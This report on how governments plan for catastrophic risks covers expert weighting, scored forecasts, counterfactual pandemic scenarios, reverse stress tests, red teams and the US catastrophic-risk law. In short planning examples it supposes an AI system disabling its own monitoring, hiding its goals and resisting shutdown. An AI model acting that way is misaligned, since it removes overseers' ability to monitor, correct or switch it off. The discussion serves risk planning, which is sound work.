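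Each expert's score on the test sets the weight of their estimate, so a dissenter's warning can gain or lose influence. Suppose nine experts put the probability of the virus at 0.1% and each score 0.05 on the test, while a dissenter puts it at 10%. Ignoring the reward for narrow ranges, a dissenter who scores 0.5 gets 53% of the weight, and the combined probability is 5.3%. If the dissenter scores 0.006, the combined probability is 0.23%. An equal-weight average gives 1.09% in both cases.

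Cooke reports that this weighting beat equal weighting in 49 studies published since 2006. The average error of the combined forecast was 2.2 times the true value with performance weights and 3.8 times with equal weights. Averaging the experts' middle values gave an error of about 1,470 times the true value, which is a good reason to ask experts for ranges instead of single figures. These averages depend heavily on a few enormous misses, though, and Cooke was assessing his own method.

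It is much less clear whether the test predicts skill on events nobody has seen. Scientists have used the method to estimate how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica could add to sea level rise, the gap the IPCC left in its 2007 projection. They can test glaciologists on recent measurements of melting and ice flow, but no one has watched a large ice sheet collapse. The test is relevant if a collapse would involve the same processes on a larger scale, but an expert could answer every calibration question well and know nothing useful about a process that has not started yet.

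Supporters can reply that someone who is overconfident about things that can be measured is unlikely to be more careful about things that can't. That is a reasonable argument for reducing the influence of the worst performers, but a weaker one for trusting the best performers on rare catastrophes, because the test is too short. With 14 questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect only 0.7 true answers above the high value (14 × 5%), so the test barely measures skill with 1-in-20 events and can't measure it at all with 1-in-1,000 events.

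The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a rough test of weighting forecasts by accuracy. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the two groups would have received similar weights, and the gap between their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe would not have narrowed.

The UK government's guide mentions no test of accuracy for the experts who review the register. Even a short test would be useful for hazards with long records, such as floods and influenza, because the test questions would closely resemble the ones the experts have to judge.

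### Adding scored forecasts to foresight

Organisers can also test people on forecasts of real events. In June 2024 staff from the Strategic Foresight Unit told the OECD's expert group on AI futures about a trial with Hypermind, a forecasting company. Members would estimate the probability of some of the AI risks and benefits the group had identified, and the unit would compare their answers with those of superforecasters. The staff planned to send invitations that July. The method was new to the OECD, which described the trial as an experiment to find out whether such estimates would help governments with AI policy.

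The comparison is reasonable, since the two groups differed widely on AI in 2022, but a difference between them doesn't show who is right. The "high-level" forecasts the unit planned are also hard to score. "Incidents in critical systems", for example, has no deadline and no rule for settling it, while a question about whether an AI failure will cut off electricity to a million people before 2028 has both. Organisers who want scores have to turn each broad risk into several narrow questions like that, and they leave out part of the risk each time.

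Answers to narrow questions can help planners revise the probability of a scenario that nobody can score. Suppose planners give the British "Take-Off" scenario a 5% chance. They think there is a 60% chance that an AI system will be caught disabling its own monitoring by the end of 2027 if the world is heading for "Take-Off", and a 20% chance if it isn't. If a system is caught, the scenario's probability rises to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.19), or about 14%. If none is caught by then, the probability falls to about 2.6%. The 5% is still a guess, but the planners have committed in advance to how much they will change it.

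Both groups in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress. The mistake came to light only because the questions had deadlines, which is an argument for scoring forecasts. A more serious worry is that officials will trust a forecast more than they should because it is a number. Publishing forecasters' past scores beside their new estimates would help readers judge how much to trust them.

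The OECD's published AI scenarios still rely on plausibility and have no probabilities. Among British public bodies, the closest model is the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes evaluations of its own economic forecasts. Hilton recommended that risk assessors do the same. Officials could do a simple version with the register's bands if they described events that anyone could check. If they put 20 separate risks in the 5–25% band, between one and five should happen within five years. If none did, or ten did, they would have reason to doubt their estimates of the rarer disasters too.

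## Changes to how scenarios are made and used

Scored forecasts and open-ended scales help only with disasters that have already been listed. British officials, for example, had no entry on their list for a nationwide coronavirus epidemic. Planners have several methods for finding such gaps, and reformers have proposed laws and institutions to make officials act on the findings.

### Wild cards that nobody can veto

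Organisers often keep wild cards apart from their main scenarios, as the Government Office for Science did in 2023 when it listed superintelligence separately from its five AI scenarios. If exercises had to include a wild card, organisers would start by listing extreme events, including some that participants had rejected as implausible. An outsider would pick one, or draw it by lot, so that no department could keep out an awkward subject. Participants would then work out how the event would affect their own plans. They would record which parts would fail and what they would change, so that others could later check whether the wild card had made any difference.

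The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, suggests several possible wildcards for the next few years, including solar flares that wipe out satellite communications, a runaway cascade of space debris and a large accident in synthetic biology. It also recommends asking what an organisation would regret not having done. For example, solar flares and space debris could both cut off satellite signals, so a ground-based backup for satellite navigation would help after either. Planners can see that without knowing which is likelier.

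### Making a near miss worse

Planners can also start from a past event and imagine how it could have gone worse, which is called a downward counterfactual. The idea comes from psychology, and Gordon Woo, a visiting professor at University College London, applies it to natural hazards in *Downward Counterfactuals* (2025). A planner takes an event that did limited damage, makes one feature worse, and follows the consequences until the event becomes a disaster or dies out.

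SARS is a good subject for a scenario. In 2002–03 it infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800 before health workers contained it. Without controls, each patient infected roughly three others, but patients were seldom infectious before they fell ill, so hospitals could isolate them in time. If isolation prevents 80% of the infections that happen after symptoms begin, each patient infects about 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 others, and the outbreak dies out.

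Now suppose that half of all infections happen before symptoms. Isolation can't prevent those, so each patient infects 3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.8 others. If both outbreaks start with 100 infected people, the tenth round of infection produces less than one new case in the original outbreak and about 35,700 in this one. At eight days a round, ten rounds take less than three months.

To turn this into a planning scenario, officials need to know what they would have to do. If each of those 35,700 patients had ten contacts, tracers would have to reach 357,000 people in eight days, or about 45,000 a day. If the first wave infected 5% of Britain's 67 million people, 335,000 would die at SARS's fatality rate of about 10%, and 33,500 at a rate of 1%. Planners should keep both versions, because a virus that spreads before symptoms could be severe or mild. Even the lower toll is more than 300 times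 the 100 deaths that Britain's register gave as its worst case for an emerging disease in 2017.

The example benefits from hindsight, because COVID-19 does spread before symptoms. But a planner in 2004 would not have needed to guess, because doctors already knew that people with influenza can infect others before they feel ill. The scenario only combines the known behaviour of two diseases.

The same method works for nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that American missiles were coming, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned. A scenario in which he passed the warning on and his superiors had only minutes to decide would give Britain's entry on nuclear miscalculation the sequence of events it lacks.

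*Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* extends the method to natural hazards that combine with human failures, and notes that no databases of such combinations exist. In its 2023 work on hazards that could escalate to global catastrophe, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction called for a better understanding of extreme scenarios, partly to improve preparation for unforeseen events and partly to model how failures spread from one system to another. Such modelling would correct a weakness in national risk registers, which mostly rate each hazard alone. But the office can only advise governments, so it cannot require them to write such scenarios.

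Counterfactuals may still miss disasters that resemble nothing in the past. Woo (2022), in *Reimagining the History of Extreme Events*, acknowledged that Nassim Taleb, who helped to analyse the death tolls of epidemics, doubted that any algorithm could find unrecognised disasters. This doubt is strongest for AI. Planners can imagine a worse version of a minor AI incident, but they would have to change so much to reach a global catastrophe that the original incident would give them little guidance.

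### Starting from the failure

For unlikely catastrophes, planners can begin with the disaster and work backward, asking at each step what must have happened just before. Britain's "Take-Off" scenario ends with an AI system in control of critical services. For that to happen, somebody must have given the system access, its developers must have missed or ignored signs of its hidden goals, and operators must have been unable to switch it off. Each condition has earlier causes. A hospital, for instance, might be unable to switch its system off because it no longer has staff who can do the work by hand.

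If all three conditions are necessary, blocking any one prevents the disaster. Multiplying three separate probabilities would not give the overall risk, though, because a system that can hide its goals is probably also good at resisting shutdown.

In an ordinary stress test, a bank imagines a shock, such as a fall in house prices, and calculates its losses. In a reverse stress test, it works out what loss would ruin it and then looks for events that could cause one. Financial regulators adopted reverse stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis.

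Officials could use a reverse stress test to fill the gaps in Britain's nuclear scenario. In an invented example, a country eats 100 units of food a month, grows 60, imports 40 and has 200 in store. To last a year, the stores can supply only about 17 units a month, so the country runs short if imports fall by more than about 42%. Planners could then ask scientists whether a distant nuclear war could cut imports that far for a year, which is much easier to answer than how likely the war is. If it could, the country would need to store more food, up to 280 extra units if imports stopped completely.

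### Attacking the plan

The UN used red teams to shorten its list of global risks, and governments could also use them to test finished plans. The team receives a plan and its assumptions and looks for ways they could fail. The plan's writers must then answer each criticism in writing, and someone outside both groups settles any remaining disputes.

This could help because, according to Thomas Scherer's review for fp21, groups tend to make riskier decisions when their more cautious members fear looking like the pessimist. Red-team members have less to fear, since they are expected to be pessimistic. However, a team that depends on the plan's writers for its next assignment may soften its criticism, and a team from the writers' own profession may share their blind spots. Britain's pandemic advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, according to Hallett, so a red team answering to the same officials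 might not have been much more willing to do so.

Computers can test a plan under far more conditions than a team can. The RAND Corporation developed a method called robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on how likely events are or what a policy would do. Analysts list the uncertain inputs, simulate the plan under many combinations of them, look for what the failures have in common, and change the plan. They want a plan that does reasonably well across most futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

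For example, suppose planners want to rely on isolation alone to stop the altered SARS outbreak. They try three levels of contagiousness, three shares of infections occurring before symptoms, and three levels of isolation, which prevent 50%, 70% or 90% of infections after symptoms begin. Together these make 27 futures. The table shows how many of the three isolation levels would stop the outbreak for each combination of contagiousness and share of infections before symptoms.

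| Infections before symptoms | Each patient infects 1.5 others without controls | Each patient infects 2.5 others | Each patient infects 3.5 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 25% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Isolation works in 12 of the 27 futures. If half of infections happen before symptoms, isolation fails against the two more contagious viruses even at its most effective. Planners who see this know they need another measure, such as quarantining contacts before they fall ill.

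Scherer describes an early study that used 30 inputs and 1,611 futures to test two climate policies, a carbon tax and a subsidy for low-carbon technology. The tax was always worth having, and so was the subsidy except where climate damage was small and new technology spread easily, so the analysts needed probabilities for only those two conditions. This helps when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI. But a computer varies only the inputs that people give it. A pandemic model that left out lockdowns, as Britain's planners did, would not have tested them, however many futures it ran.

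### Giving someone the job

A scenario that exposes a weakness is of little use if nobody has to fix it. Hilton found that no central body checked departments' plans, and he told Parliament in 2021 that departments also lacked a pool of experts to help write them. He recommended an independent chief risk officer with a supporting unit. Many companies have a similar system, in which managers handle the risks in their own areas, a chief risk officer on the board supervises them, and auditors with some independence check that the system works.

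Hilton argues that the unit should be independent because Britain's most successful long-term planning and least political research tend to come from bodies outside ministerial control, such as the Office for Budget Responsibility. A standing unit would also keep working on a danger after public interest had faded. The main drawback is that a unit responsible for extreme risks has a reason to exaggerate them, so the audit function should check the unit's scenarios as well as the departments' plans.

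Follow-up also needs money. Governments could require departments to publish every weakness they find in an exercise, along with either a funded plan to fix it, with a named official and a deadline, or a statement that ministers accept the risk. Such a rule would not have created more staff after Exercise Cygnus, Britain's 2016 influenza rehearsal, but it would have required the government either to fund remedies or to state publicly that it accepted leaving the country unprepared.

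Hilton describes a company practice that would make such statements more exact. Companies write one set of scenarios that assumes no precautions, to compare the size of different risks, and another that includes their precautions, to show how much damage they still accept. If, for example, Britain's plans would halve the register's pandemic toll of 840,000, ministers would have to say whether they accept 420,000 deaths or want to pay for more protection.

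### The American law and the RAND assessment

The United States has gone further by making the study of extreme risks a legal duty, under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the original bill would have created an interagency committee to study these risks and judge whether the government could keep working through each. In the final law, Congress gave the task to the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with FEMA, the federal disaster agency.

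The U.S. Code requires the secretary to send Congress an assessment that includes expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, and to add a strategy for protecting civilians to each federal emergency plan. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise, and the secretary must report the results to Congress.

The strategy's planning assumptions are unusually harsh. Officials must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, possibly including power, water and health care. They must also assume that state and local governments are largely inoperable and that the armed forces can't help much. Congress has in effect required planners to start from a system's failure, as in a reverse stress test, instead of from a disaster the system can handle.

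The deadlines are weaker. FEMA has a year to hold the exercise, but the year begins only when officials add the strategy to the emergency plans, and Congress set no deadline for adding it. There seems to be no public sign that officials have added the strategy or that FEMA has held the exercise. Legis1, a news site that covers Congress, reports that the results of FEMA's national exercises stay secret, so FEMA might have held one privately. In that case, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had fixed any weaknesses the exercise revealed.

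RAND carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. It was due in December 2023 but appeared at the end of October 2024, according to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed unclassified research on six dangers, and the table shows four of them.

| Danger | Likelihood | Change in the next decade | Ways to respond and recover |
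|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics will increase, with little evidence on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Hazard rising, though medicine is improving | Develop vaccines and drugs faster, communicate better |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising | Store food and medical supplies, plan for government to continue |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Probably rising, by an unknown amount | "Not applicable" |
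| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Steady | Plan evacuations and replacement supplies |

The other two dangers were asteroid or comet impacts and severe climate change. Willis and colleagues concluded that the overall risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing. They judged each danger by deaths and by its effects on ecosystems, governments, economies and people's ability to live well. A disaster that destroyed a country's institutions but killed relatively few people could therefore count as a catastrophe. This is an improvement on a register that scores deaths but doesn't distinguish between tolls above 1,000.

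Willis and colleagues gave few probabilities. They argued that the evidence on novel dangers was too thin, and that comparing such different risks by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead they described how each disaster could unfold and where people could interrupt it. That is a reasonable way to choose precautions, but Congress had asked for expert estimates of the combined risk, and they did not list that among their tasks. Legislators with limited budgets still have no rough figure for comparing the six dangers.

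The blank entry for AI is harder to defend. Willis and colleagues gave no ways to respond and recover because they were so uncertain how a catastrophe would happen. But a hospital can practise working without its AI systems whether they fail because of a hostile system, a cyberattack or a power cut, and Willis and colleagues could have identified that measure through a reverse stress test without specifying the cause. Elsewhere they did recommend testing plans against many scenarios to find their weaknesses, and choosing plans that officials can adjust as they learn more.

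The assessment seems to have had little effect. Its recommendations were broad, such as a larger research programme and more international cooperation, and FEMA, the agency responsible for the next steps, has been in turmoil. In 2025 President Trump set up a council to review FEMA and dismissed all the members of the agency's existing advisory council, according to the Congressional Research Service.

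An executive order of March 2025 gave US officials 240 days to produce a national risk register and moved infrastructure policy from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). The White House published its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) in June 2026. If the register ranks only risks whose likelihood officials can estimate, it will have the same difficulty with AI and engineered pathogens that Britain has had.

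The U.S. Code requires the next assessment in 2033, ten years after the first. That interval is reasonable for volcanoes but far too long for AI, because the length of the software tasks that AI can complete grew from minutes to half a day between 2024 and 2026.

### Whether any of this changes decisions

Nobody seems to have shown that compulsory wild cards, downward counterfactuals, reverse stress tests or red teams have changed a government's preparations for a global catastrophe. The evidence on foresight exercises in general is also poor. Scherer cites case studies of Dutch provinces and municipalities in which researchers struggled to find any connection between the exercises and later policy. Twenty years after a 1997 exercise on health care in New Zealand, participants said that people had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them. A year after a workshop on farming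 in Mali, 62% of participants said it had led them to do something new, but the researchers found no obvious change in policy.

The US Coast Guard is the most encouraging case. It held its first scenario exercise in 1998, and some of that planning reportedly helped it adapt quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It has repeated the exercise every few years since 2003, and more than 1,000 staff have taken part in total. Much of the evidence is self-reported by participants, but the case fits Scherer's tentative finding that foresight works better when leaders support it and it is part of normal planning.

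One study that Scherer cites supports the use of extreme scenarios more directly. It found that decision-makers were more likely to avoid the worst outcomes when analysts emphasised the worst case instead of the most likely one. This finding does not show that the benefits of those choices outweighed the downsides.

### The cost of inventing disasters

The choice of disaster in a scenario can influence what people want to spend money on. In workshops about infrastructure, participants changed their opinions of investments depending on how useful the investments were in their scenario. An organiser who wanted more spending on bunkers could therefore pick a nuclear scenario.

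Planners can limit this by allowing only one or two changes to a real event and requiring each to have a precedent. The altered SARS outbreak meets both conditions. This rule would exclude loss of control of AI, which has no precedent. For that scenario, planners would need a different safeguard, such as a written chain of causes that a red team has tried and failed to refute.

Extreme scenarios can also exhaust the people who work on them. About 950 people spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, or roughly 13 years of one person's work. A one-day workshop for 20 people takes less than a hundredth of that time, so officials could use workshops for most wild cards and save full rehearsals for the few that expose serious weaknesses. A study of 70 companies suggests that companies can do too much foresight. Those whose foresight matched their needs had an average profitability of 16% seven years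 later, against 10% for those that did too little or too much. Other differences between the companies could explain the gap.

The most serious objection is that preparing for rare disasters will take money from work on more likely harms. Willis and colleagues report the view that warnings of an AI catastrophe distract governments from the harm AI already does to privacy and equality. In practice, as The Strategist concedes, preparation for rare disasters often loses out instead, because near-term priorities usually come before long-term precautions.

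Willis and colleagues recommend favouring measures that help against several dangers, which eases the conflict. Backup water and power would be useful after a flood as well as a nuclear war, so a government could justify them by the risk of flooding alone. Measures such as asteroid deflection, which help against only one rare danger, have to compete with vaccinations and flood defences, so a government has to estimate how likely that danger is.
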